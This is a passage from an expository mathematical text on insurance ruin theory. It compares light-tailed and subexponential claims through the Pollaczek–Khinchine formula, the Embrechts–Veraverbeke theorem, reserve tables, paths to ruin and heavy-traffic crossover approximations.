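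| x | P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X₁ > x), exponential claims | The same ratio, Pareto claims |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 2.67 |
| 20 | 21 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 101 | 2.06 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.01 |

Nair, Wierman and Zwart (2022) use "catastrophe principle" for cases where one term accounts for a large sum, and "conspiracy principle" for cases where many terms contribute.

### Lognormal and Weibull claims

A lognormal claim has a normally distributed logarithm. A Weibull claim, suitably scaled, has tail e^(−x^β), which is heavy when the shape parameter β is below 1. Both distributions have finite moments of every order, and their tails eventually fall below every negative power of x, so they are not regularly varying. The bound of 8 in the Pareto argument has no counterpart here because F̄(x/2)/F̄(x) grows without limit.

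The splitting argument still works with a better bound. When β = 1/2, for example, F̄(x) = e^(−√x). The chance that both claims exceed x/2, divided by F̄(x), is e^(−0.41√x), which tends to zero and is about 1 in 63 at x = 100. In the integral, the fraction F̄(x − y)/F̄(x) equals e^(√x − √(x−y)). Because the square root flattens as its argument increases, √x − √(x−y) is at most √y/2 for y up to x/2. The fraction is therefore at most e^(√y/2), whose average over all claims y is 2. Because this average is finite, dominated convergence applies, and the integral again tends to 1.

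Foss and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test, which the lognormal and all heavy-tailed Weibull distributions pass. They use a finer test due to Pitman to show that even a tail of e^(−x/ln x), which is almost exponential, is subexponential.

The shape parameter β of Weibull claims changes how a large sum arises. Given the sum of two claims, the first claim's share tends to be close to 0 or 1 when β = 1/2, and more so when the sum is 25 than when it is 10. When β = 1, the exponential case, every share is equally likely. When β = 2, the two claims tend to be nearly equal.

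### Why R cannot exist

Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, which Chistyakov also proved. To see why, choose a fixed y and a larger x, and let z be the size of one of two claims. If z is at most y, the other claim exceeds x − z with probability at least F̄(x). If z is between y and x, that probability is at least F̄(x − y). And if z exceeds x, the other claim can be anything. Adding the three cases and dividing by F̄(x) gives

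P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) ≥ 1 + F(y) + (F(x) − F(y)) · F̄(x − y)/F̄(x).

The left side tends to 2 and F(x) tends to 1, so the limit superior of F̄(x − y)/F̄(x) is at most 1. The ratio is never below 1, so it tends to 1.

If claims have a long tail, then for any positive r, F̄(x+1) is at least e^(−r/2)F̄(x) once x is large enough. Each unit step in x then multiplies e^(rx)F̄(x) by at least e^(r/2), so this product grows without limit. Claims above x alone contribute at least e^(rx)F̄(x) to E[e^(rX)], so E[e^(rX)] is infinite for every positive r and the adjustment coefficient R cannot exist.

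No exponential bound on ψ(u) holds for subexponential claims, whatever the method of proof. The first claim arrives by time 1/λ with probability 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, and the insurer collects at most c/λ in premiums before then. Ruin follows if that claim exceeds u + c/λ. Hence ψ(u) is at least 0.63F̄(u + c/λ), which exceeds any bound of the form Ke^(−ru) for large enough u.

### Record lows and the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula

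Counting the surplus's record lows gives a formula for ψ(u) that needs no exponential moments. The first record low occurs when the surplus first drops below its starting level, the second when it first drops below the level of the first, and so on. Each record low lowers the running minimum by some amount, and ruin occurs when these amounts add up to more than u.

The proof of Cramér's limit used the fact that the first drop below the starting level has density k(y) = (λ/c)F̄(y), where y is the distance below that level. Foss and colleagues derive this density from the exponential waiting times between claims. Another way to see it is to rotate the surplus graph by 180 degrees.

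If a surplus path runs for time t, never falls below its starting level, and ends at height z above it, then rotating the path by 180 degrees gives one that also ends z above its start, but at its highest level so far. The two paths are equally likely, because claims are independent and a Poisson process looks the same in both directions of time. So the expected time the surplus spends near height z before its first record low equals the expected time it spends near z while at a record high. The surplus reaches each level as a new record high exactly once and passes through it at speed c. The expected time it spends between heights z and z + dz before its first record low is therefore dz/c for every z.

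From height z, a claim of size z + y takes the surplus to exactly y below its starting level. If claims have density f and arrive at rate λ, adding up over all heights gives

k(y) = (λ/c)∫_0^∞ f(z + y) dz = (λ/c)F̄(y).

This density adds up to ρ, the probability that a first record low ever happens. Given that it happens, its size has density F̄(y)/μ. This is the integrated tail distribution, and its tail is

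F̄_I(x) = (1/μ)∫_x^∞ F̄(y) dy.

Some authors leave out the division by μ, which changes the constants in later formulas but not their meaning.

For exponential claims, the integrated tail equals the claim tail. For Pareto claims, it decays more slowly by one power of x. In the heavy standard example, F̄(x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3) and F̄_I(x) = (1 + x/2)^(−2). Each new record low is on average 2 below the previous one, which is twice the average claim. This drop includes only the part of the claim that falls below the previous record, but larger claims are more likely to set a record, and this more than offsets the excluded part.

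After each record low the business starts afresh from its new level, so another follows with probability ρ and none with probability 1 − ρ. The number of record lows is therefore n with probability (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, which is a geometric distribution. If L₁, L₂, … are their sizes, independent draws from the integrated tail distribution, then

ψ(u) = (1 − ρ) Σ ρⁿ P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, ….

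This is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, named after two mathematicians who worked on queues. It is exact for every starting surplus and any claim distribution with a finite mean, as long as ρ is below 1.

In the standard example ρ is 5/6, so there are five record lows on average with either exponential or Pareto claims. The L's add up to 5 on average with exponential claims and 10 with Pareto claims. We can also check the formula with the exponential case. Suppose the L's are exponential with mean 1 and each one is the last with probability 1/6. There is at least one L with probability 5/6, and given that, their total is exponential with mean 6. So ψ(u) = (5/6)e^(−u/6), which matches the result of the martingale argument.

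### The Embrechts–Veraverbeke theorem

Suppose that the integrated tail distribution is subexponential. Dividing the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula by F̄_I(u) gives

ψ(u)/F̄_I(u) = (1 − ρ) Σ ρⁿ P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u)/F̄_I(u).

By definition (a), each ratio on the right tends to n as u grows. If the limit can be taken term by term, the right side tends to (1 − ρ) Σ nρⁿ, which is the mean number of record lows, ρ/(1 − ρ). This gives the theorem:

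ψ(u) ~ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] F̄_I(u).

The limit needs some care because the sum has infinitely many terms, and for any fixed u the ratios with large n are nowhere near n. A bound due to Kesten controls them. For any positive ε there is a constant K such that

P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > x) ≤ K(1 + ε)ⁿF̄_I(x) for all n and x.

The proof is by induction. Foss and colleagues show that, beyond some fixed x, adding one more term multiplies the largest possible ratio by at most 1 + ε/2 and then adds a constant, so the ratio grows more slowly than (1 + ε)ⁿ. In the standard example we can take ε = 0.1, which makes the terms of the series at most a constant times (11/12)ⁿ. These bounds have a finite sum, so dominated convergence applies.

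When the initial surplus u is large, the probability of ruin is approximately the average number of record lows, ρ/(1 − ρ), times the probability F̄_I(u) that the drop to a given record low exceeds u. Ruin in any other way has negligible probability by comparison as u grows.

The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) equals 1/θ, where θ is the safety loading. Doubling the loading therefore halves the ruin probability for large u. With light-tailed claims, the loading also enters the exponent, so doubling it reduces the ruin probability by a factor that grows with u.

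The theorem took almost twenty years to assemble. Chistyakov introduced the class of distributions in 1964 to study branching processes, which model populations whose members live for random times and leave random numbers of offspring. If the average number of offspring is below 1 and lifetimes are subexponential, a population still alive after a very long time almost always consists of a single long-lived member. Foss and colleagues trace the name "subexponential" to a 1972 book by Athreya and Ney, which also contains Kesten's bound.

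Goldie and Klüppelberg credit Teugels with recognising in 1975 that the subexponential class mattered for insurance. They also cite results by Pakes (1975) on waiting times in queues and by Veraverbeke (1977) on random walks, and work by Embrechts, Goldie and Veraverbeke (1979) that the theorem relies on. The theorem appeared in *Estimates for the probability of ruin* (Embrechts and Veraverbeke, 1982).

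### Which claims satisfy the theorem

The formula ψ(u) ~ [ρ/(1 − ρ)]F̄_I(u) holds only if the integrated tail is subexponential. For independent positive L₁, …, Lₙ with tail F̄_I, the ratio P(L₁ + … + Lₙ > u)/F̄_I(u) cannot tend to a limit below n. The ratio ψ(u)/F̄_I(u) is a weighted average of these ratios. Under the formula, this average tends to its lowest possible limit, so each ratio must tend to its own minimum. The ratio for n = 2 therefore tends to 2, which is the definition of subexponentiality. Goldie and Klüppelberg add a third equivalent condition, that the largest total drop in the surplus, whose tail is ψ(u), is subexponential.

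The ruin formula can hold even when the claims are not subexponential. For example, claims that are powers of 2, with the probabilities given earlier, are not even long-tailed. But integrating their tail smooths out its sudden drops, and the integrated tail is subexponential by one of Foss and colleagues' criteria, so the formula holds.

Conversely, subexponential claims with a finite mean can have an integrated tail that is not subexponential. Foss and colleagues construct an example in which the claim tail equals e^(−√x) at a sequence of points and falls exponentially between them. The points are about 1, 7, 31 and 2,200, and the next has 38 digits.

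An insurer is unlikely to meet such a distribution. Klüppelberg found a slightly stronger condition that makes both the claims and their integrated tail subexponential:

∫_0^x F̄(x − y)F̄(y) dy / F̄(x) → 2μ.

Distributions that satisfy it are called strong subexponential. They include the Pareto, lognormal, heavy-tailed Weibull, Burr and log-gamma distributions whenever the mean is finite.

For strong subexponential claims there is also a formula for ruin within a limited period t:

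ψ(u, t) ~ [λ/(c − λμ)] ∫_u^(u + (c − λμ)t) F̄(v) dv.

As t grows, the upper limit of the integral tends to infinity and the formula reduces to the earlier theorem. For the heavy standard example with u = 100, the formula gives a probability of about 0.0006 for ruin within the first 100 units of time, 30% of its value for eventual ruin. The relative error tends to zero as u grows, at the same rate for short and long periods. Korshunov's *On subexponential tails for the maxima of negatively driven compound renewal and Lévy processes* (2016) extends this result to waiting times that are independent but not exponential.

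The original theorem also holds for such waiting times. The formula for eventual ruin stays the same, with ρ calculated from the average waiting time, so whether claims arrive regularly or in bursts makes no difference in the limit. It does make a difference with light-tailed claims, because the equation E[e^(RY)] = 1 depends on the whole distribution of the waiting time.

Interest on the surplus changes the formula more. Goldie and Klüppelberg report that, with regularly varying claims and a constant positive interest rate, ψ(u) is asymptotically proportional to the claim tail F̄(u) instead of the integrated tail. In the heavy standard example, the ruin probability would fall as u⁻³ instead of u⁻².

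### Reserves for exponential and Pareto claims

In the heavy standard example ρ/(1 − ρ) is 5, so the theorem gives

ψ(u) ≈ 5(1 + u/2)^(−2).

With Pareto claims, the ruin probability is about 0.0019 at u = 100 and 0.00002 at u = 1,000. With exponential claims, it is 40,000 times smaller at u = 100 and less than 1 in 10⁷² at u = 1,000.

The formula is a limit for large u, and Konstantinides (2011), in *Extremal Subexponentiality in Ruin Probabilities*, warns that its accuracy varies widely over the range of surplus that matters in practice. It does not seriously overstate the danger here, however. Foss and colleagues give a lower bound that holds for every u. A sum of record lows is at least as large as its largest term, so replacing each sum in the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula by a maximum can only reduce the result. The series then adds up to

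ψ(u) ≥ F̄_I(u)/(θ + F̄_I(u)).

At u = 100 this bound is 0.00192, almost the same as the theorem's value. A reserve calculated from the theorem is therefore very close to a minimum, and the insurer may need more.

The table gives the starting surplus u required for each target ruin probability δ. The exponential figures are exact, and the Pareto figures come from solving 5(1 + u/2)^(−2) = δ.

| Ruin probability δ | Reserve, exponential claims | Reserve, Pareto claims |
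|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 139 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 54 | 445 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 68 | 1,412 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 82 | 4,470 |

Each tenfold reduction in the ruin probability adds 13.8 to the exponential reserve but multiplies the Pareto reserve by about 3.2, the square root of 10. For a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, the exponential reserve equals the expected profit from about 400 units of time, while the Pareto reserve equals the expected profit from more than 22,000. An insurer can therefore achieve very small ruin probabilities cheaply with exponential claims but probably can't achieve them with Pareto claims.

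Higher premiums also reduce the required reserve by a smaller proportion when claims are heavy-tailed. If the loading doubles to 40%, the reserve needed for a one-in-a-million probability of ruin falls from 82 to 47 with exponential claims, but only from 4,470 to 3,160 with Pareto claims.

The exponent α matters much more than the loading. For Pareto claims with mean 1 and tail (1 + x/(α − 1))^(−α), the theorem gives a reserve of

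u = (α − 1)[(1/(θδ))^(1/(α−1)) − 1].

With a loading of 20% and a target ruin probability of one in a million, the required reserve is about 510 for α = 4, 4,470 for α = 3 and 5 million for α = 2. The mean claim and the premium are the same in all three cases, so an insurer that knew both exactly could still be wrong about its reserve by a factor of thousands.

Konstantinides lets α fall towards 1 while holding the mean claim fixed. Almost all claims become tiny, and a few extremely rare, extremely large ones make up the mean. For any given surplus, the ruin probability then rises towards ρ, its value for an insurer with no surplus. At α = 1.01, claims above one million arrive only about once in 120 million units of time, but the lower bound above shows that an insurer with a surplus of one million has a ruin probability of at least 80%, compared with 83% for one with no surplus.

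## How ruin comes about in the two regimes

The formulas for ψ(u) give the probability of ruin but not the events that lead to it. When the starting surplus u is large, almost all surplus paths that end in ruin decline fairly steadily if claims are light-tailed, but rise at the normal rate until the claim that causes ruin if claims are subexponential.

### How ruin reweights the claims before it

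Suppose that the first few claims, minus the premiums collected while waiting for them, add up to a net loss of s. The surplus is then u − s. Later claims do not depend on earlier ones, so the probability of ruin from there is ψ(u − s). Compared with all paths, the paths that end in ruin therefore begin in this way more often by a factor of

ψ(u − s)/ψ(u).

For light-tailed claims, ψ(u) ~ Ce^(−Ru), so this factor tends to e^(Rs) as u grows. The loss s is a sum of steps Y = X − cT, each a claim minus the premiums collected since the previous claim, so e^(Rs) is the product of e^(RY) over the claims. The steps therefore stay independent, but the probability of each value of Y is multiplied by e^(RY). The new probabilities still sum to 1 because E[e^(RY)] = 1, the equation that defines R. Probabilists call this reweighting exponential tilting.

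For subexponential claims, the factor tends to 1 as u grows, for any fixed s, because ψ(u) is asymptotically proportional to a long-tailed function. In the limit, the first few claims on a path to ruin therefore have the same distribution as on any other path.

In the standard light-tailed example, an early net loss of 10 is 5.3 times as common on paths to ruin as on paths in general, but in the heavy-tailed example with u = 1,000, it is only 1.02 times as common.

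The same factor helps with simulation. From u = 50 in the light example, only about one simulated path in 5,000 ends in ruin, so estimating ψ(u) by counting ruins takes many paths. Glynn (2010), in *Recent Results in Heavy-tailed and Dependent Risk Theory*, describes the usual remedy, which is to simulate a different process that reaches ruin more often and then correct for the change. The ideal process multiplies the probability of each move from surplus y to surplus z by ψ(z)/ψ(y). ψ is unknown, but an approximation will do. For light tails, the approximation e^(−Ru) gives exponential tilting. For heavy tails, Blanchet and Glynn used the large-u formula for ψ and rescaled the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

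### Light tails: a long run of slightly bad luck

Asmussen (1982), in *Conditioned Limit Theorems Relating a Random Walk to its Associate*, extended the tilting result from the first few claims to the whole path. If ruin occurs from a large u, the proportion of all claims along the path that fall below any given size is close to its value under the tilted distribution. The same is true of the waiting times.

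Since e^(RY) = e^(RX) · e^(−cRT), the claim sizes and waiting times tilt separately. The claim density changes from f(x) to e^(Rx)f(x)/m(R), which gives more weight to large claims. The claim rate rises from λ to λ + cR.

In the light standard example, R = 1/6 and c = 1.2, so the claim rate and the mean claim size both rise from 1 to 1.2. The claims remain exponential. They now cost 1.44 per unit of time on average, against premiums of 1.2, so the surplus falls on average by 0.24 per unit of time instead of rising by 0.2.

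The earlier estimate that ruin from u = 50 takes about 208 units of time uses this speed. About 250 claims arrive in that period, and the largest averages 7.3, compared with 5.9 in an ordinary period of the same length, so no single claim would look unusual.

The claim that causes ruin tends to be larger than a typical tilted claim. Asmussen points out that the last few steps have a different distribution, for a reason related to the waiting-time paradox. A bus passenger who arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long gap between buses than in a short one. Similarly, the claim that takes the surplus below zero is more likely to be a large one. In the example, the surplus just before ruin averages 2.2 and the deficit averages 1, so the last claim averages 3.2. About one ordinary claim in 25 is larger than that.

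Tilting affects larger claims more than smaller ones. In the mixture from the earlier comparison of adjustment coefficients, one claim in ten comes from a distribution with a much larger mean. On the way to ruin, these claims become about 34% larger and 34% more frequent, while the rest become only about 2% larger and 2% more frequent. The bad luck that leads to ruin therefore comes mostly from the larger claims, even though the tail is light.

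The decline is close to a straight line only when u is large. Asmussen shows that the path's deviations from the line grow like the square root of u, while the line's length grows like u. For u = 50, the surplus halfway to the time of ruin is about 25, with a standard deviation of 13, or about half the mean. For u = 5,000, it is about 2,500, with a standard deviation of 134, or about 5% of the mean.

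The time of ruin is also roughly normal, with a variance proportional to u. In the example the variance is 250u, so the standard deviation is about 112 for u = 50. For u = 10, the normal approximation puts 88% of ruins before time 100 and 26% before time 10, while the exact values quoted earlier are 89% and 15%. The approximation is therefore less accurate for early ruin.

After ruin, claims return to their usual pattern. *Local tail asymptotics for the joint distribution of length and of maximum* (2019) describes this for a random walk that reaches an unusually high level. The walk climbs at the tilted rate, then comes back down at its ordinary rate. An insurer that could keep operating with a negative surplus would therefore start gaining 0.2 per unit of time again, and would take 5 units of time on average to return to zero from a deficit of 1.

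This sudden recovery happens because the business never changed. Every claim on the path came from the ordinary distribution, and the claims look tilted only because we selected the paths that ended in ruin.

### Heavy tails: normal growth, then one claim

In *Large deviations results for subexponential tails, with applications to insurance risk*, Asmussen and Klüppelberg (1996) confirmed what they call the "folklore" that a single big jump causes ruin when claims are subexponential.

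A short calculation shows where the result comes from. Let d = c − λμ be the normal growth of the surplus per unit of time. If nothing unusual has happened by time s, the surplus is about u + ds. A claim arriving then causes ruin with a deficit of more than y if it exceeds u + ds + y, which has probability F̄(u + ds + y). Claims arrive at rate λ, so the total probability of such an event at any time after t is

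λ∫_t^∞ F̄(u + ds + y) ds = [ρ/(1 − ρ)] F̄_I(u + dt + y).

Setting t and y to zero gives [ρ/(1 − ρ)]F̄_I(u), which is the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula for ψ(u). Paths with normal growth and one enormous claim therefore account for practically all of the ruin probability when u is large.

Dividing by ψ(u) gives the joint distribution of the ruin time τ and the deficit D, given that ruin happens:

P(τ > t, D > y | ruin) ≈ F̄_I(u + dt + y)/F̄_I(u).

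The precise theorem, as Goldie and Klüppelberg state it, measures these quantities in units of

a(u) = ∫_u^∞ F̄(x) dx / F̄(u).

This is the mean excess, the average amount by which a claim exceeds u, given that it does. Write G for the amount by which the surplus just before ruin exceeds its starting value. Then, given ruin and as u grows, the three quantities G/a(u), dτ/a(u) and D/a(u) converge jointly to V, V and T, where

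P(V > x, T > y) = (1 + (x + y)/(α − 1))^(−(α−1))

for regularly varying claims with exponent α > 1, and

P(V > x, T > y) = e^(−(x+y))

for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull claims. The same variable V appears twice because the surplus grows at its normal rate until ruin, so its growth G is close to dτ. The theorem also covers the path itself, which approaches a straight line with slope d. Its conditions are slightly stronger than subexponentiality, but the standard claim distributions with a finite mean satisfy them.

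The function a(u) sets the scale of the deficit because the deficit is the part of a claim that exceeds the surplus. It also sets the scale of the ruin time, because the danger falls noticeably only once the surplus has grown by an amount comparable to a(u), which takes about a(u)/d units of time.

For the heavy standard example, a(u) = 1 + u/2. With u = 1,000, this gives the following figures for insurers that are ruined.

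| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time of ruin | 2,100 | 5,000 |
| Surplus just before ruin | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Ruinous claim | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Deficit at ruin | 400 | 1,000 |

Half of these insurers survive for more than 2,100 units of time. The largest ordinary claim in that time is typically about 27 times the mean claim. Then a claim arrives that averages 3,000 times the mean. The means in the table are well above the medians because the limiting distributions are also Pareto, with infinite variance for α = 3.

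The deficit also depends on when ruin happens. A claim that exceeds a surplus of v does so by 1 + v/2 on average, so when v is large, the deficit averages about half the surplus held just before the claim. An insurer whose surplus has grown from 1,000 to 3,000 is less likely to be ruined than before, but if the next claim did ruin it, the average deficit would be about 1,500 instead of 500.

With Weibull claims, a single claim again causes ruin, but it exceeds the surplus by relatively little. If the claims have tail e^(−√(2x)), and therefore mean 1, the mean excess is 1 + √(2u), or about 46 at u = 1,000. At the same loading, ruin then takes about 230 units of time and the average deficit is about 46, although the ruinous claim is still more than 1,000 times the mean claim. In the limit, the deficit does not depend on the time of ruin, because e^(−(x+y)) is the product of a function of x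 and a function of y.

Griffin and Maller (2012), in *Path Decomposition of Ruinous Behavior for a General Lévy Insurance Risk Process*, describe the time to ruin as of order u in both regimes. In the heavy-tailed regime, this is correct for power-law claims, but for Weibull and lognormal claims a(u) grows more slowly than u, so ruin comes sooner relative to the starting surplus.

An insurer with heavy-tailed claims is more likely to be ruined in its first year than in any later one, unlike an insurer with light-tailed claims. Its probability of ruin per unit of time is roughly λF̄(u + dt), which is highest at the start and falls as the surplus grows. In the light-tailed example with u = 50, ruin in the first unit of time is practically impossible.

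The two regimes also differ after ruin. An insurer that could continue with a deficit of 1,000 and normal growth of 0.2 per unit of time would need about 5,000 units of time to get back to zero. It would then have a 5/6 chance of falling below zero again, as any insurer with no surplus does in the standard example, but these later deficits would average only 2. Goldie and Klüppelberg describe the same pattern in a queue, where one very long service time causes a huge backlog and smaller "aftershocks" follow as the backlog clears.

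The single-claim result also holds under some kinds of dependence. *On exceedance times for some processes with dependent increments* (2012) extends the limit for the ruin time to processes that start afresh at random moments but can have dependent claims between those moments. Glynn considers claims that each carry over a fraction β of the previous one. A very large claim γ is then followed by claims of about βγ, β²γ and so on, and the whole cluster, including the first claim, adds up to about γ/(1 − β). This cluster has much the same effect on the ruin probability as one claim of that total size. With β = 1/2, though, the first claim is only half of the total, so an insurer might have a moment to react before the rest arrive.

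### Why the likeliest route differs

In *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, Wierman imagines asking 50 students for their heights and their numbers of Instagram followers. The heights add up to about 300 feet, and the followers to 1,025,000. The natural explanation is that many of the students are slightly over six feet tall, and that one is a celebrity with about a million followers. Nair and colleagues call these the "conspiracy" and "catastrophe" principles. Similarly, ruin from a large surplus typically comes from many somewhat large claims when claims are light-tailed, and from one very large claim when they are heavy-tailed.

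When an event can happen in many ways, all of them improbable, it usually happens in the least improbable way. For light-tailed claims, we can compare the routes by asking how likely the surplus is to fall at a steady speed v until it reaches zero. Each unit of time spent falling at that speed multiplies the probability by about e^(−I(v)), where

I(v) = max over r of (rv − g(r)),

and g(r) = λ(m(r) − 1) − cr is the function from the proof of Lundberg's inequality. In the light standard example, this works out as I(v) = (√(1.2 + v) − 1)². The table applies it to a surplus of 50. The probabilities leave out factors that change slowly with u, so they are useful only for comparison.

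| Route from 50 to zero | Time taken | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falling by 0.1 per unit of time | 500 | 0.00005 |
| Falling by 0.24 per unit of time | 208 | 0.00024 |
| Falling by 0.5 per unit of time | 100 | 0.00010 |
| Falling by 1 per unit of time | 50 | 0.000008 |
| A single claim above 50 | None | 2 in 10²² |

A slower fall needs milder bad luck in each unit of time, but the bad luck must last longer. The most likely speed of fall is the one that minimises I(v)/v, the exponential rate at which the probability shrinks per unit of surplus lost. That speed is 0.24, and the minimum is 1/6, which is R. At this speed, each unit of time multiplies the probability by e^(−0.04), or about 0.96. Losing a surplus of 50 takes about 208 units of time, which leaves a probability of 0.00024, still about a billion billion times the probability of a single claim above 50.

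With heavy-tailed claims, a large loss is more likely to come from one claim than from several smaller ones. In the heavy standard example, one particular claim exceeds 1,000 with probability 8 in a billion. Two particular claims both exceed 500 with probability 4 in 10¹⁵, and ten all exceed 100 with probability 6 in 10⁵². An insurer with a surplus of 1,000 is in serious danger for the equivalent of about 2,500 claims, which contain about 3 million pairs. Even after allowing for the greater number of pairs, a single claim above 1,000 is about 1,600 times as likely as two above 500.

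For exponential claims, by contrast, the probability is e^(−1,000) in all three cases, and the number of ways to split the loss is enormous.

A single large claim is less dominant as a route to ruin under heavy tails than steady decline is under light tails. According to Glynn, when tails are light, competing routes become exponentially rare relative to the main one as u grows. When claims have power-law tails, their share falls only like 1/u. For small surpluses, even heavy-tailed ruin usually happens because ordinary claims accumulate. Glynn's formula for the crossover to single-claim ruin, which applies when the loading is small, gives a surplus of about 16 in the heavy standard example. Under some insurance contracts, such as those that cap each claim, ruin requires two or more large claims.

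### Warning signs and stopping early

Since later claims do not depend on earlier ones, anyone who knows the claim distribution can calculate the probability of ruin from the current surplus alone. In the light example, an insurer whose surplus falls from 50 to 25 becomes 65 times as likely to be ruined. In the heavy example, a fall from 1,000 to 500 makes ruin only 4 times as likely, and most insurers that are ruined never have such a fall first.

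Now suppose that an insurer stops taking on risk as soon as its surplus drops below a fifth of its starting value. In the light-tailed example, this threshold is 10. Ruin can then happen only if the claim that takes the surplus below 10 also takes it below zero. When claims are exponential, a claim that crosses the threshold does this with probability e^(−10). The rule divides the ruin probability by about 4,000.

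In the heavy-tailed example, the alarm level is 200, and the rule prevents only about one ruin in 50. In nearly all the other ruins, a single claim takes the surplus from above its starting value to below zero, so the alarm and the ruin happen at the same moment. Raising the alarm level to 800 would make little difference.

| | Exponential claims, u = 50 | Pareto claims, u = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
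| Probability of ruin | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| What an observer sees before ruin | Claims 20% larger and 20% more frequent, with the surplus falling by 0.24 per unit of time | Normal claims, with the surplus rising by 0.2 per unit of time |
| Average time to ruin | About 208 | About 5,000 |
| Average size of the largest claim | About 7 | About 3,000 |
| Average deficit at ruin | 1 | About 1,000 |
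| Effect of stopping at a fifth of the starting surplus | Ruin about 4,000 times less likely | Ruin about 2% less likely |

In the light-tailed example, insurers rarely trigger the alarm, but most that do would have recovered without it. An insurer with a surplus of 50 has about a 1 in 940 chance of ever falling below 10. Without the rule, only 19% of the insurers that fall that far would be ruined, so the rule shuts down about four healthy insurers for every one it saves from ruin.

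It also assumes that the insurer knows its claim distribution. Otherwise, a steady decline could result from either bad luck or premiums that were too low from the start, and the chance of recovery is very different in the two cases.

Griffin and Maller call the subexponential model "very extreme and uninformative" because its paths look normal until the ruinous claim. They also criticise the light-tailed model for leaving out the disasters found in real insurance data. An insurer facing heavy-tailed claims can reduce its risk, but it must act before any sign of trouble. In the heavy-tailed example, closing after 1,000 units of time, whatever the insurer's results, cuts the probability of ruin by about 70%. Excess of loss reinsurance reduces the risk more, because it caps the insurer's loss on the single claim that would have caused ruin.

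## Cases between the two regimes

Both accounts of ruin are limiting results for a large starting surplus, and both assume that the claim tail behaves the same way however large the claims get. Many insurers fit neither well. An insurer with heavy-tailed claims may hold only a moderate surplus, or its claims may be capped. Another insurer's claim tail may be light, but so close to heavy that no adjustment coefficient R exists.

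### Heavy-tailed claims and a moderate surplus

If claims have a finite variance, many ordinary claims together produce fluctuations that are roughly normal, even when the tail is heavy. The diffusion approximation therefore replaces the surplus with the Brownian motion that earlier gave a ceiling on R. Its ruin probability is

e^(−2θμu/E[X²]).

In the heavy standard example this equals e^(−0.1u), and the single-claim formula for the same insurer is 5(1 + u/2)^(−2). The exponential formula is correct in the limit as the safety loading θ tends to zero, and the power law is correct as u tends to infinity.

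Olvera-Cravioto, Blanchet and Glynn (2010), in *On the transition from heavy traffic to heavy tails*, obtain both formulas from the Pollaczek–Khinchine series. In the heavy example, there are five drops to successive record lows on average, with a mean size of 2. Their sum can exceed u because there are unusually many of them, roughly u/2, or because one of them is unusually large. The first case has a probability of about (5/6)^(u/2), or e^(−0.091u), which is close to the Brownian formula. The second gives the single-claim formula.

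To find where the second route takes over, set the two formulas equal and take logarithms. For a Pareto tail with exponent α above 2, and ignoring constants, this gives

2θμu/E[X²] ≈ (α − 1) ln u − ln(1/θ).

The solution is of order 1/θ, apart from a logarithm, so ln u is roughly ln(1/θ) and the right side is roughly (α − 2) ln(1/θ). The crossover surplus is therefore

u* ≈ (α − 2) · (E[X²]/2μ) · (1/θ) ln(1/θ).

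Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues prove that the change from the Brownian formula to the single-claim formula is sharp when the loading θ is small. As θ tends to zero, so does the relative error of the Brownian formula for initial capital up to cu*, for any fixed c < 1, and that of the single-claim formula for initial capital above Cu*, for any fixed C > 1.

At realistic loadings the change is much more gradual. For the heavy example, this formula gives the crossover of 16 quoted earlier. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues' version, which replaces θ with 1 − ρ, gives 21.5, but the two curves cross near 48. Even at a loading of 1%, the formula gives about 920, while the curves cross near 1,800, because the terms it leaves out shrink very slowly.

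The table compares the approximations with the true ruin probability, computed by numerically integrating the exact solution for these Pareto claims. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues recommend the combined formula, which adds the estimates for the two routes. In the single-claim route, it allows for the surplus that the other record lows have already used up.

| Starting surplus u | True ruin probability | Brownian formula | Single-claim formula | Combined formula |
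|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 0.041 | 0.203 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.0067 | 0.0074 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.00005 | 0.0019 | 0.0037 |

At u = 20 the Brownian formula is only 9% too low, so ruin there is mostly an accumulation of ordinary claims. At u = 100 it is too low by a factor of about 80. The two simple formulas are most misleading near u = 50, where they almost agree but both give less than a third of the true value. Many ruins from that surplus combine a fairly large claim with some accumulation of ordinary ones, and neither formula includes these cases. The single-claim formula is still noticeably low at u = 100. A ruin probability of 1 in 1,000 requires a reserve of about 165, not the 139 this formula gave earlier.

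Asmussen and Binswanger (1997), in *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*, found the same problem with other claim distributions. In one of their examples, claims are lognormal with mean 1 and the loading is 10%. At a surplus of 1,000, a standard numerical recursion gives a ruin probability of 0.011, while the single-claim formula gives 0.0057. The formula agrees with their simulations at a surplus of 10,000, where the ruin probability is only about 1 in 29,000. They conclude that the formula often becomes accurate only at probabilities far smaller than are of practical interest. It is more accurate for Pareto claims than for Weibull claims, whose tails are lighter.

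They also tried a corrected Brownian formula that accounts for the skewness of claims. It worked very well for small surpluses but poorly for large ones. It also requires claims to have a finite third moment, which the standard heavy-tailed example lacks.

Light-tailed claims have no such crossover. Olvera-Cravioto and colleagues show that as the loading tends to zero, e^(−Ru) becomes accurate at every surplus. Claims with infinite variance also have no crossover from exponential to power-law decay. According to *Heavy Loads and Heavy Tails* (2023), their limit for small loadings is a Mittag-Leffler distribution, which has a power-law tail. The ruin probability therefore decays as a power law at moderate surpluses as well as large ones.

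For Weibull claims with shape β below 1, the crossover comes at a larger surplus. Glynn puts it at a multiple of (1/θ)^(1/(1−β)), so halving the loading quadruples it when β = 1/2. In *Uniform Approximations for the M/G/1 Queue with Subexponential Processing Times* (2011), Olvera-Cravioto and Glynn identify an intermediate range of surplus for some subexponential claims where neither the Brownian nor the single-claim formula is valid.

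### Claims with a ceiling

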